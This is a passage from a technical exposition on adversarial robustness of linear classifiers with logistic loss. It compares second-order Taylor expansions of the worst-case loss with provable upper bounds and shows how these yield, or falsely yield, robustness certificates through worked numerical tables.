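Up to second order, the residual does not contribute to the expected increase in loss from zero-mean random noise. *Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (2014) expands the logistic loss under such noise and finds that the first-order term, which contains the residual, vanishes, leaving v/2 times the variance of the score. This happens because the noise does not change the score on average, whereas an adversary always picks the direction that increases the loss.

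The uncertainty v is the variance of a label drawn from the model, which equals the variance of real labels only if the model's probabilities are correct. *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression* (Bach, 2010) states this condition explicitly. (The paper uses y/2 because a −1/+1 label has variance 4v.) An overconfident model has a small v even where the real labels vary a lot.

If the model's probabilities are correct, the average residual is twice the uncertainty v. Among inputs to which the model gives probability p for class +1, a fraction p have the label +1 and residual 1 − p, and the rest have residual p, so the average residual is 2p(1 − p) = 2v. At a score of 2 this average is 0.21, while the worked point has a residual of 0.119. For such a model, the averaged residual term is 4/r times the averaged uncertainty term, so for score budgets r well below 4, most of the predicted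 increase in loss comes from the residual term.

Because r is the same for every example, the average clean loss, the average q and the average v are enough to evaluate the expansion over a whole data set at any attack budget.

### How the two terms are linked

Since v = q(1 − q), the residual and the uncertainty are not independent quantities. The margin determines both. Dividing one term by the other gives

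uncertainty term = (1 − q)r/2 × residual term.

The table uses r = 1, where the residual term equals q.

| Margin m | Residual q | Uncertainty v | Residual term qr | Uncertainty term vr²/2 | Ratio (1 − q)r/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.7311 | 0.1966 | 0.7311 | 0.0983 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.2500 | 0.5000 | 0.1250 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.1192 | 0.1050 | 0.1192 | 0.0525 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 | 0.0033 | 0.50 |

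The residual term falls as the margin grows, while the uncertainty term peaks at the decision boundary and falls on both sides. The ratio of the uncertainty term to the residual term is close to zero for a confident mistake, because the residual is already near 1 and can barely grow. For a confident correct answer, the ratio approaches r/2. The uncertainty term can exceed the residual term only if r is above 2.

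At a fixed score budget, then, the split adds no information beyond the margin. Two points with the same worst-case loss can have different splits only if their score budgets differ, for example because they belong to different classifiers. A point with margin 5 and r = 4 has the same worst-case loss as the worked point at r = 1, since both have a worst-case margin of 1. Its uncertainty term (0.053) is larger than its residual term (0.027), the reverse of the order at the worked point, and the two terms together make up only about a quarter of the true increase.

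At large positive margins, q and v are both slightly below e^(−m). At m = 5, for example, q = 0.00669, v = 0.00665 and e^(−m) = 0.00674. Chardon and colleagues use the bound v ≤ e^(−|m|) to explain why observations with even moderately large margins contribute little curvature to the logistic likelihood.

Small residual and uncertainty terms therefore do not show that a classifier is robust. The rescaled weights (30, 40) give the example point a margin of 20 without moving the boundary. At ε = 0.5 the two terms add up to less than 0.000001, while the true worst-case loss is 5.0067. Ma, Faghri and colleagues had this problem in training. When they computed the derivatives at the clean input, their networks became nearly 100% confident and the penalty stopped working. They got better results by computing the derivatives at a nearby point where the network was less confident.

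### Squared and hinge losses

For the squared loss the second-order expansion is exact. Moving the input by δ changes the loss to

(s + w·δ − y)² = (s − y)² + 2(s − y)(w·δ) + (w·δ)²,

with nothing left over. Its maximum over the ball is

(s − y)² + 2r|s − y| + r²,

which is the earlier formula (|y − s| + r)² multiplied out. At the worked point with r = 1 this gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses the multiplied-out form. *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty* (2023) gives the general reason for exactness, that every derivative of the squared loss from the third onwards is zero. It keeps the Taylor notation anyway, so that the method carries over to losses without this property.

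The residual here is |s − y|, the distance between the score and the label, so it can exceed 1. The curvature is the same at every point, however confident the prediction. Cumulants also explain this constant curvature. Half the squared loss increases by r|s − y| + r²/2, which is the cumulant generating function of a normal variable with mean |s − y| and variance 1. The normal distribution is the only one whose cumulants beyond the variance are all zero.

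*SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues) gives an example in which the second-order term accounts for all of the adversarial loss. In a linear regression in d dimensions, the data vary along only one dimension. Gradient descent learns the correct weight for that dimension and leaves the other weights at their random starting values. The clean loss and every residual are then zero, so a first-order expansion predicts no increase in loss. But a max-norm attack on the unused dimensions causes a loss of order ε²d²τ², where τ is the standard deviation of the starting weights. The logistic loss cannot reproduce this example exactly, because q is never zero.

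The hinge loss is poorly suited to any such expansion. It consists of two straight pieces that meet at m = 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at m = 1, where the loss is not differentiable. The hinge loss is flat at the worked point, so the expansion predicts a worst-case loss of 0 at every budget.

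## Checking that the expansion is an upper bound, and repairing it

At the worked point with r = 1, the truncated expansion is slightly below the true worst-case loss. This estimate may be good enough for comparing training methods, but a guarantee requires an upper bound on the true loss.

Whether the expansion overestimates or underestimates the worst-case loss depends mostly on the margin. For a misclassified point, the expansion is an upper bound at every attack budget. For a correctly classified point, it is too low at least until the budget exceeds twice the distance to the boundary.

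### The sign of the remainder

After the adversary has lowered the margin by a, the loss is f(a) = ln(1 + e^(a − m)), so f(0) is the clean loss and f(r) is the worst-case loss. At a = 0, f has slope q and curvature v.

The first-order expansion is easy to place. Since f is convex, it never falls below its tangent at a = 0, so

worst-case loss ≥ clean loss + qr

for every margin and every budget. At the worked point with r = 1, the right-hand side is 0.2461.

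For the second-order expansion, Taylor's theorem with the integral form of the remainder gives the exact error:

worst-case loss − truncated expansion = ∫₀ʳ (r − a)(f″(a) − v) da.

The factor r − a is never negative, so whether the expansion is an upper bound depends on how the curvature f″(a) compares with its starting value v during the attack. The curvature is σ(1 − σ) evaluated at the current margin m − a. It is symmetric about the decision boundary, where it peaks at 1/4.

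Suppose m is positive. As a goes from 0 to 2m, the current margin falls from m to −m, so it is never further from zero than at the start. The curvature is therefore at least v throughout, the integral is positive, and the truncated expansion is below the true loss for 0 < r ≤ 2m. In input units, r = 2m means ε is twice the distance to the boundary.

If m is zero or negative, the attack pushes the margin further from zero, so the curvature never exceeds v. The integral is therefore at most zero, and the truncated expansion is an upper bound for every r. For example, with m = −1 and r = 1, the expansion gives 2.1426 and the exact loss is 2.1269.

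Both results come from the sign of the third derivative,

f‴(a) = f″(a)(1 − 2σ(a − m)).

This is positive while the current margin is positive, and negative once the point is misclassified. The curvature therefore rises at the start of an attack on a correctly classified point, and a quadratic with constant curvature v does not account for that rise. When the attack starts from a misclassified point, the curvature falls and the quadratic overestimates the loss.

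The result for misclassified points also appears in probability theory, as a bound on the cumulant generating function of B, the Bernoulli variable with mean q. Berend and Kontorovich (2012), in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass*, proved that the mean and variance terms bound this function for all r ≥ 0 when q is at least 1/2, which is equivalent to m ≤ 0. Their proof treats r above and below 4 separately and is less direct than the integral above. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) shows that the same bound holds for all r, including negative values, only at q = 1/2, where the third cumulant vanishes. Only r ≥ 0 is relevant here because an adversary always lowers the margin.

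### How far the failure extends

Beyond r = 2m the curvature is below v, but the expansion is still too low at first. The slope of the error with respect to r is σ(r − m) − q − vr, which rises from zero until r = 2m and then falls without limit. The error therefore grows, peaks, and then falls through zero exactly once. The table gives the score budget at which the error crosses zero.

| Margin m | Expansion provably too low up to r = 2m | Expansion actually catches up at r |
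|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 13.85 |
| 5 | 10 | 294 |

For small margins the crossing is near 4m, and for large margins it is near 2/q, which grows exponentially with the margin. At the worked point, the crossing is at r = 13.85, which corresponds to an attack budget of 2.77, almost seven times the distance to the boundary. The expansion underestimates the loss most near r = 8.4, where it is 1.57 too low.

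Scaling up the weights makes the problem worse. With weights (6, 8), the boundary is still 0.4 away, but the expansion stays too low until ε is about 10.7. Lowering the clean loss by growing the weights also widens the range of ε over which the expansion understates the worst-case loss.

Zhang and colleagues claim that mixup training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, but their theorem bounds only the truncated expansion of that loss. It shows that the quadratic approximation to the mixup loss is at least as large as the truncated expansion, for weights that give every training point a margin of at least zero. For every point with a positive margin, the truncated expansion is below the true worst-case loss until r is well past 2m, so the mixup approximation could be below the true loss too.

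Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) avoid this confusion in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* by finding the perturbation that maximises the quadratic and then evaluating the network's actual loss there. The result is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the adversary could choose this perturbation. They also bound the gap between this loss and the worst-case loss by 2ε times the gradient norm, plus 2ε² times the Hessian norm, plus a term in ε³ that depends on the third derivatives.

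For a linear classifier the distance is zero, since δ* maximises both the quadratic and the true loss. But the first two terms of the theorem's bound sum to 0.448 at the worked point with ε = 0.2, more than twice the entire increase in loss. The theorem supports the idea that smoother networks have smaller gaps, but it is too loose to correct the expansion here.

### Bounds from the slope and the curvature

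The simplest valid upper bound uses the fact that the slope of f is a probability and so never exceeds 1. Integrating from 0 to r gives

worst-case loss ≤ clean loss + r.

At the worked point with r = 1 this is 1.1269, far above the true loss of 0.3133. The bound is much tighter for misclassified points, where the slope is already close to 1. As r grows, its excess over the true loss rises towards ln(1 + e^m), which is 2.127 at m = 2 but only 0.127 at m = −2. Because the excess stays below that limit, this is the bound to fall back on when the budget is very large.

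The second derivative never exceeds 1/4. Integrating it twice gives

worst-case loss ≤ clean loss + qr + r²/8,

or 0.3711 at the worked point. The only change from the truncated expansion is that the largest possible uncertainty, 1/4, replaces v. At m = 0 the two formulas are the same.

The curvature bound is Hoeffding's lemma applied to the Bernoulli variable B. For any random variable X between 0 and 1, ln E[e^(rX)] is at most r E[X] + r²/8. Berend and Kontorovich recall the usual proof, which is the same double integration.

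Statisticians use the same inequality to fit logistic regressions. Anceschi, Rigon and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal lower bounds for logistic log-likelihoods*, trace it to Böhning and Lindsay (1988). The logistic loss is the negative log-likelihood, so changing the sign of the paper's lower bounds gives upper bounds on the loss.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, train neural networks on a softmax version of the curvature bound. With two classes and outputs of s/2 and −s/2, their formula reduces to the one above. For a network, they evaluate it at a perturbation found by a fast attack, so it bounds the loss only at that perturbation. Unlike with a linear classifier, that loss may be below the maximum over the ball.

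### Bach's bound

The curvature bound replaces the uncertainty v with 1/4, which makes it loose for a confident prediction. At m = 5, v is 0.0066, so the replacement multiplies the second-order term by almost 38. Bach gives a bound that keeps v and limits how fast the curvature can change.

The factor 1 − 2σ in the third derivative is between −1 and 1, so |f‴| ≤ f″. The rest of the proof is three integrations.

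1. The derivative of ln f″(a) is f‴(a)/f″(a), which is between −1 and 1. Integrating from 0 to a gives ve^(−a) ≤ f″(a) ≤ ve^a.
2. Integrating again bounds the slope: q + v(1 − e^(−a)) ≤ f′(a) ≤ q + v(e^a − 1).
3. A last integration, from 0 to r, bounds the loss itself.

The result is

clean loss + qr + v(e^(−r) + r − 1) ≤ worst-case loss ≤ clean loss + qr + v(e^r − 1 − r).

At the worked point with r = 1, the two sides are 0.2848 and 0.3215. The lower bound always improves on the first-order expansion, but for a correctly classified point and r up to 2m, the truncated expansion is an even better lower bound.

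Bach proved a version for functions of many variables and used it to study changes in the weights with the inputs fixed. Here the input changes instead, but the one-variable lemma behind the general result applies directly.

The condition |f‴| ≤ f″ is a variant of self-concordance, a property from optimisation theory that requires |f‴| ≤ 2(f″)^(3/2). The logistic loss fails the original condition when the model is confident: at m = 5, |f‴| is 0.0066 and the limit is 0.0011. Later papers use other names for the variant. *DADA* (2025) calls it quasi-self-concordance and restates Bach's upper bound. *Bernstein-type dimension-free concentration for self-normalised martingales* (2025) derives the same inequality for the logistic loss as a case of generalised self-concordance.

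For small r, the truncated expansion is below Bach's upper bound by about vr³/6 and below the true loss by about v(1 − 2q)r³/6, so the bound is very tight when q is small. At m = 5 and r = 1, the bound is 0.01818 and the true loss is 0.01815.

For large r, this bound is too loose to be useful, because it lets the curvature keep growing exponentially even though the true curvature starts falling at the decision boundary. At the worked point with r = 5, the bound is 15.7 and the true loss is 3.05.

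### Adding a cubic term

One can also repair the expansion by adding the largest error that it could make. The third derivative of the logistic loss never exceeds 1/(6√3), about 0.0962, a value it reaches at a margin of about 1.32. Integrating this limit three times gives

worst-case loss ≤ clean loss + qr + vr²/2 + r³/(36√3).

The last term is about 0.016r³. At the worked point with r = 1, the bound is 0.3147, which is 0.0014 above the true value and closer to it than Bach's bound is.

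Bach objects that bounds of this kind ignore the local curvature because they use a uniform limit on the third derivative. The objection is right for confident points. At m = 5 and r = 1, the cubic bound is 0.0328, almost twice the true loss. But the margin of the worked point is near where the third derivative peaks, so the uniform limit loosens the bound only slightly there. For small budgets, the cubic bound is tighter than Bach's when v is above 0.0962, which corresponds to margins between about −2.1 and 2.1.

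### The best quadratic bound

Since v/2 is too small a coefficient for r² and 1/8 is larger than necessary, it is natural to ask for the smallest one that works at every budget. For m ≠ 0, the Kearns–Saul inequality gives

worst-case loss ≤ clean loss + qr + r²(1 − 2q)/(4m).

At the worked point the coefficient is 0.0952, compared with 0.0525 for v/2 and 0.125 for the curvature bound. With r = 1 the bound is 0.3413.

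According to Khribch and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds*, Kearns and Saul stated the inequality in 1998 with only a sketch of a proof, and Berend and Kontorovich published a full one in 2012. Anceschi and colleagues discuss a quadratic bound on the logistic log-likelihood that Jaakkola and Jordan published in 2000. This bound is the same inequality, because its coefficient in the notation used here is tanh(m/2)/(4m), and tanh(m/2) = 1 − 2q.

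Jaakkola and Jordan write the logistic loss at a margin u as −u/2 + ln(e^(u/2) + e^(−u/2)). The second term is a concave function of u², so it is never above its tangent at u² = m². Replacing the term with this tangent, substituting u = m − r and collecting terms gives the bound.

For a correctly classified point, no smaller coefficient works at every budget, because the bound equals the true loss at r = 2m, where the margin has gone from m to −m and u² is back at its starting value. At the worked point, this happens at ε = 0.8, and both equal 2.1269. For a misclassified point, the two are equal at a negative r, which the adversary never uses, and the smaller coefficient v/2 is enough.

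Schlemm (2014), in *The Kearns-Saul inequality for Bernoulli and Poisson-binomial distributions*, proved a more detailed result that Berend and Kontorovich had left open. Consider the ratio

(worst-case loss − clean loss − qr)/r²,

which is the coefficient that would make a quadratic exact at budget r. Schlemm showed that it rises until r = 2m and falls afterwards. At the worked point it starts at v/2 = 0.0525, reaches 0.0671 at r = 1 and 0.0820 at r = 2, and peaks at 0.0952 at r = 4. It is back at 0.0525 at r = 13.85, where the truncated expansion finally catches up.

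Schlemm's theorem also gives a way to tailor the bound. If the score budget will never exceed some R, and R is at most 2m, then the ratio at R is a valid coefficient for every r up to R. Taking R = m gives the coefficient

c = (ln 2 − clean loss − qm)/m²,

which makes the bound exact when the adversary just reaches the boundary. Anceschi and colleagues arrive at the same quadratic by another route and extend it past the boundary with an absolute-value term. For m > 0, their bound becomes

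clean loss + qr + cr² + (1 − 2q − 4cm) × max(0, r − m).

It equals the true loss at r = 0, r = m and r = 2m, and never exceeds the best quadratic bound. At the worked point with r = 1, it gives 0.3281.

The improvement is greatest for very confident models. With the weights (30, 40) and ε = 0.5, where the truncated expansion is almost zero and the true loss is 5.01, the valid bounds differ widely:

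- Bach: 148.4
- curvature: 78.1
- slope: 25.0
- best quadratic: 7.81
- piecewise quadratic: 5.39

### The values side by side

The next table compares the formulas at the worked point, with m = 2. The score budgets correspond to attack budgets of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 3.

| Formula | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 5 | r = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order (lower bound) | 0.1865 | 0.2461 | 0.3653 | 0.7229 | 1.91 |
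| Bach, lower bound | 0.1977 | 0.2848 | 0.4845 | 1.1436 | 3.38 |
| Truncated expansion | 0.1997 | 0.2986 | 0.5753 | 2.0354 | 13.73 |
| Exact worst-case loss | 0.2014 | 0.3133 | 0.6931 | 3.0486 | 13.00 |
| Cubic | 0.2017 | 0.3147 | 0.7036 | 4.0401 | 67.85 |
| Bach, upper bound | 0.2021 | 0.3215 | 0.8262 | 15.6754 | over 340,000 |
| Piecewise quadratic | 0.2070 | 0.3281 | 0.6931 | 3.0897 | 21.73 |
| Best quadratic | 0.2103 | 0.3413 | 0.7461 | 3.1029 | 23.33 |
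| Curvature | 0.2178 | 0.3711 | 0.8653 | 3.8479 | 30.04 |
| Slope | 0.6269 | 1.1269 | 2.1269 | 5.1269 | 15.13 |

The truncated expansion is below the exact loss in every column but the last. The ranking of the upper bounds changes with the budget r. The slope bound is the loosest at r = 1 and the tightest at r = 15, while Bach's bound is close to the exact loss at r = 1 and far above it at r = 15.

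### Which bound to use

These bounds are useful when a calculation needs a polynomial in r, or needs the residual and the uncertainty as separate terms.

For a point with m ≤ 0, the bound to use is the truncated expansion up to r = 2/q and the slope bound beyond it. For a correctly classified point, the choice also depends on the budget. Among the slope, curvature and Bach bounds, the best at m = 2 is Bach's up to r = 2.18, the curvature bound from there to r = 7.05, and the slope bound after that. In general, the slope bound becomes tighter than the curvature bound at r = 8(1 − q). In the next table, the choice is among all the upper bounds above.

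| Margin | Small budgets | Medium budgets | Large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | truncated, to r = 2.74 | slope | slope |
| 1 | cubic, to r = 0.79 | piecewise quadratic, to r = 6.45 | slope |
| 2 | cubic, to r = 1.84 | piecewise quadratic, to r = 9.72 | slope |
| 5 | Bach, to r = 4.40 | piecewise quadratic, to r = 24.0 | slope |

The smaller of two valid upper bounds is also a valid upper bound, so readers need not memorise the thresholds. Code can compute several upper bounds and keep the minimum, provided that it includes the truncated expansion only when m ≤ 0. Similarly, the larger of two valid lower bounds is a valid lower bound.

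Over a data set, the tightest bound comes from taking the smallest bound at each point and then averaging. But the slope, curvature, cubic and Bach bounds are linear in the clean loss, q and v, so their averages can be computed at any budget from the averages of those three quantities, even when the individual margins are no longer available. The best quadratic and the piecewise bound need the margin of every point.

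Averaging over points can also hide the failure of the truncated expansion. Take two points with margins of 2 and −1, and let r = 1. The expansion is 0.0146 too low at the first point, which is correctly classified, and 0.0157 too high at the second. Its average is 1.2206 and the true average is 1.2201, so someone who checked only the average would mistake the expansion for a tight upper bound. Tests in code should therefore compare the expansion with the exact loss point by point.

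## Turning a loss bound into a robustness certificate

An upper bound on the worst-case loss certifies that a prediction is robust if the bound is below the loss at which the prediction can change. For the logistic loss, this threshold is ln 2 (about 0.693), the loss of a model that gives both classes probability 1/2.

### The log 2 threshold

For a point with margin m and a score budget r, three statements are equivalent:

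- the classifier labels the point correctly under every perturbation in the attack budget
- m > r
- the worst-case logistic loss is below ln 2.

The lowest margin in the ball is m − r. If it is positive, every prediction in the ball is correct; otherwise, the perturbation δ* causes a mistake. The worst-case loss, ln(1 + e^(r − m)), is below ln 2 exactly when e^(r − m) < 1, which means r < m.

Dividing m > r by ‖w‖₂ gives ε < m/‖w‖₂, so the largest certifiable radius is the distance to the boundary. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) call a radius sound if no perturbation within it changes the prediction, and complete if, for every greater length, some perturbation of that length does. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) calls its version of the linear certificate exact, but its proof applies Cauchy–Schwarz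 once and establishes only soundness, since proving completeness requires δ*.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reaches the same radius using randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. For a two-class linear classifier, the vote always agrees with the original prediction, and the certified radius is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₂.

That formula takes an absolute value where m/‖w‖₂ multiplies by the label, so it measures how stable the prediction is, whether or not the prediction is correct. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, use a measure of this sort and point out that a classifier with a constant output is perfectly robust but useless. If the worked point had the label −1, its prediction would still be stable under perturbations of norm up to 0.4, but it would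 be wrong. The loss threshold rules this case out, because the clean loss would already be 2.1269.

Any valid upper bound on the worst-case loss that is below ln 2 certifies the point, because the true worst-case loss cannot exceed the bound. The threshold is ln 2 for losses computed with natural logarithms and 1 for losses in bits. *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows that a cross-entropy below ln 2 also guarantees a correct prediction when there are more than two classes, because the true class then has a probability above one half.

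For the hinge and squared losses, the threshold is 1. The worst-case hinge loss is below 1 if and only if m > r. A squared loss below 1 also guarantees a correct prediction, but the worked point has a clean squared loss of exactly 1, so this test cannot certify it at any radius.

### Solving for the radius

Let g = ln 2 − clean loss be the amount by which the loss can rise before it reaches the threshold. At the worked point g = 0.5662. Each upper bound grows with r, so it crosses ln 2 once, and it certifies every score budget below the crossing. Setting the increase in each formula equal to g gives

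- slope: r = g
- curvature: r = 4(√(q² + g/2) − q)
- Bach: the solution of qr + v(e^r − 1 − r) = g, which bisection finds quickly
- truncated expansion: r = (√(q² + 2vg) − q)/v
- first order: r = g/q

The next table gives the results at m = 2, along with those for the remaining upper bounds. Dividing by ‖w‖₂ = 5 converts them to input units.

| Formula | Radius in score units | Radius in input units | Valid? |
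|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.566 | 0.113 | yes |
| Curvature | 1.704 | 0.341 | yes |
| Bach | 1.816 | 0.363 | yes |
| Best quadratic | 1.892 | 0.378 | yes |
| Cubic | 1.980 | 0.396 | yes |
| Piecewise quadratic | 2 | 0.4 | yes |
| Exact | 2 | 0.4 | yes |
| Truncated expansion | 2.340 | 0.468 | no |
| First order | 4.750 | 0.950 | no |

The piecewise quadratic certifies the exact radius because it equals the true loss at r = m. But it requires the margin m as an input, and dividing m by ‖w‖₂ already gives that radius. The clean loss alone determines the margin, through m = −ln(e^loss − 1), so the slope certificate has no practical use for a two-class linear model either. Counterparts of these certificates are useful for models whose exact radius is too hard to compute.

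Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, prove the slope certificate for general models. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of input, and every loss below a threshold means a correct prediction, the smallest successful attack has length at least (threshold − loss)/L. They recommend a loss whose sign shows whether the prediction is correct, namely the largest wrong-class output minus the true-class output. For a two-class linear model, this loss is −m, its threshold is 0 and L is ‖w‖₂, so the certificate equals the exact radius, 0.4. The logistic loss has the same L, but the gap to its threshold is 0.566 instead of 2, so its certified radius is 72% smaller.

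With curvature bounds too, it is better to bound the score than the loss whenever the score is available. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) certifies neural networks using proven bounds on the curvature of the difference between two class scores. A linear score has no curvature, so this method would return the exact distance, while the curvature bound on the logistic loss gives only 0.341.

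### Two false certificates

The truncated expansion "certifies" the worked point up to ε = 0.468. A perturbation of length 0.45 is enough to refute this:

δ = −0.45 × (3, 4)/5 = (−0.27, −0.36).

The moved input is (0.13, −0.16), and its score is 0.39 − 0.64 = −0.25, so the prediction flips. The true loss there is 0.8259. With r = 2.25, the truncated expansion gives 0.1269 + 0.2682 + 0.2658 = 0.6609, which is below ln 2.

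The same failure occurs at every correctly classified point. At r = m the true loss is exactly ln 2 and the truncated expansion is below it, so the expansion reaches the threshold at a larger r and gives a radius that is too large. The excess is slight for uncertain predictions (at m = 1 the radius is 1.027 instead of 1) and enormous for confident ones, since the radius is roughly 1.18e^(m/2) when m is large. With the weights (30, 40), which put the worked point at a margin of 20, the truncated expansion certifies a radius of about 519 in input units, although the boundary is only 0.4 away.

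The formula for the truncated radius already appears in a result about neural networks. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) replaces the loss with its second-order expansion and derives lower and upper bounds on the smallest perturbation that brings the loss to ln 2. The bounds coincide when the gradient lies along the direction of greatest curvature, as it always does for a linear classifier, and at the worked point both equal 0.468. The paper states that the result assumes the quadratic approximation holds, and uses it to motivate a training method, not to certify robustness. Treating the lower bound as a guarantee ignores that assumption. Zhang and colleagues come closer to making this mistake when they describe their attack radii as ones that mixup "protects for", because their theorem bounds only the truncated expansion.

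Both formulas can prove that a point is vulnerable. The first-order expansion is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so once it reaches ln 2, an attack must succeed. The truncated expansion is also a lower bound up to r = 2m, which is 4 here. It reaches ln 2 at r = 2.340, so the point is vulnerable at that budget. Together with Bach's certificate, this places the true radius between 1.816 and 2.340 without the exact formula.

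### What happens at large margins

The valid certificates change in very different ways as the model becomes more confident. All radii below are in score units, so the true radius equals the margin.

| Margin m | Slope | Curvature | Bach | Truncated (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.973 | 0.949 | 1.027 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 1.704 | 1.816 | 2.340 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 2.317 | 4.647 | 13.40 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 2.355 | 9.634 | 173.7 |

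The slope certificate is ln 2 minus the clean loss, so it cannot exceed ln 2 = 0.693. For the curvature certificate, r²/8 alone must stay below ln 2, which limits r to √(8 ln 2) = 2.355. The cubic certificate cannot exceed 3.51. The certificate from the best quadratic has no upper limit, but its radius grows only like √(4m ln 2), because the quadratic's coefficient is close to 1/(4m) at large margins.

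The certified radius from Bach's bound grows with the margin m because the bound uses the local curvature. When m is large, q and v are both close to e^(−m), and the equation for the radius becomes approximately e^(−m)(e^r − 1) = ln 2. The solution is close to m + ln(ln 2), or m − 0.367, so the certificate falls short of the margin by about 0.37 even as m grows.

A fixed ceiling in score units corresponds to an input radius that shrinks as the weights grow. With weights (30, 40), a point whose true distance is still 0.4 has a slope certificate of 0.014, a curvature certificate of 0.047 and a Bach certificate of 0.393.

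Finlay and Oberman observe that shrinking a model's gradients doesn't necessarily make it more robust, since the gap to the threshold may shrink too. They conclude that the slope certificate approaches zero when the output probabilities are very flat or very steep. For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, this is true only of steep probabilities. As the weights shrink towards zero and the probabilities flatten, the gap and the Lipschitz constant L shrink at the same rate, and the certificate approaches half the distance to the boundary. It never exceeds half, because the clean loss falls by at most 1/2 per unit of margin above zero.

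### From one point to a data set

The robust error rate of a data set is the fraction of its points that the adversary can get misclassified. For a linear classifier, this is the fraction with m ≤ r, or equivalently the average worst-case 0-1 loss from the formula in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022).

The average worst-case logistic loss gives an upper bound on this rate. Divide each point's worst-case loss by ln 2. The result is at least 1 if the attack succeeds, and above 0 if it fails, so it is never below the point's 0-1 loss. Averaging over the points gives

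robust error rate ≤ mean worst-case loss / ln 2.

In this example, four points have margins of 4, 3, 2 and 0.5 under the weights (3, 4), and the budget is ε = 0.2, so r = 1.

| Margin | Lowest margin | Worst-case loss | Loss / ln 2 | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.0486 | 0.070 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1269 | 0.183 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3133 | 0.452 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9741 | 1.405 | 1 |
| Mean | | 0.3657 | 0.528 | 0.25 |

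The bound is 53% and the true rate is 25%. About a third of the bound comes from points that the adversary cannot cause to be misclassified. The hinge loss gives a tighter bound here. Its worst-case values are 0, 0, 0 and 1.5, so their mean is 0.375, and dividing by its threshold of 1 gives a bound of 37.5%.

A single confident mistake can make the logistic bound much looser. Adding a fifth point with a margin of −5 and a worst-case loss of 6.0025 raises the bound to 215%, while the true rate is only 40%. Capping each ratio at 1 before averaging lowers the bound to 54%, but this requires the individual losses, and counting those at or above ln 2 gives exactly 40%. The averaged bound is therefore useful only when a paper reports just the mean loss.

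A mean worst-case loss below ln 2 does not certify any particular point. The four points have a mean of 0.3657, but one of them fails. To certify every point from the mean alone, the sum of the worst-case losses has to be below ln 2, so with 1,000 points the mean would have to be below about 0.0007.

When the exact loss is not available, it is better to certify points one at a time and count those that fail. *MACER* (2020) calls the resulting error rate the certified robust error. A point counts as correct only if its certified radius reaches ε. No valid certified radius exceeds the true one, so the certified robust error is an upper bound on the true robust error. In the four-point example, the curvature and Bach certificates both give 25%, which is exact. The slope certificate gives 100% because it cannot certify any point at r = 1. A count based on the truncated expansion can be too low.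 At r = 5, for example, it counts every point with a margin between 3.22 and 5 as robust, although all of them are vulnerable.

The mean loss can also rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Consider three points at (0.7, 0.7) and one at (0.19, 0.7), all labelled +1, with ε = 0.2. The classifier with weights (10, 0) has lowest margins of 5, 5, 5 and −0.1, while the one with weights (0, 1) has a lowest margin of 0.5 at every point.

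| Weights | Mean worst-case loss | Bound on robust error | True robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 0.191 | 28% | 25% |
| (0, 1) | 0.474 | 68% | 0% |

A classifier can have a lower worst-case loss than another but a higher robust error. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove this for cross-entropy and any positive budget by constructing data on which a classifier with robust error near 100% has a lower worst-case loss than one with no robust errors. They also prove that the only losses that always rank classifiers by robust error are rescaled 0-1 losses with a constant added for each label.

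Their theorems allow arbitrary scoring functions and data chosen to cause problems, so they show what can happen rather than what usually happens. By contrast, Dobriban and colleagues show that for two spherical Gaussian classes and linear classifiers without an intercept, minimising the expected worst-case loss also minimises the robust error, for any strictly decreasing loss. Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, note that this does not hold in general, since the loss is only an upper bound on the error.

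In the example, the scale of the weights causes the reversal. Replacing (0, 1) with (0, 10) changes no prediction but reduces the bound from 68% to about 1%. Because rescaling w and b leaves the robust error unchanged, one can compute the bound at several scales and keep the smallest. For the four points in the earlier table, this lowers the bound only from 53% to 50%.

### Checking a published certificate

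These checks apply to linear classifiers and to most certificates for other models.

1. Find out whether the radius guarantees a correct prediction or only an unchanged one. An average of |s|/‖w‖₂ over a test set includes stable mistakes.
2. Look for a proof behind every constant. Singla and Feizi use curvature limits that hold for all inputs, and warn that loose limits make the certificate vacuous, though it remains valid. Finlay and Oberman estimate their constants from samples of the data, and say that this makes the result a heuristic measure of robustness.
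3. If the argument uses a Taylor expansion, find the remainder. Finlay and Oberman's first-order certificate subtracts an explicit error term. With an error term of r²/8, it becomes the curvature certificate and gives 1.704 at the worked point. With no error term it gives 4.750.
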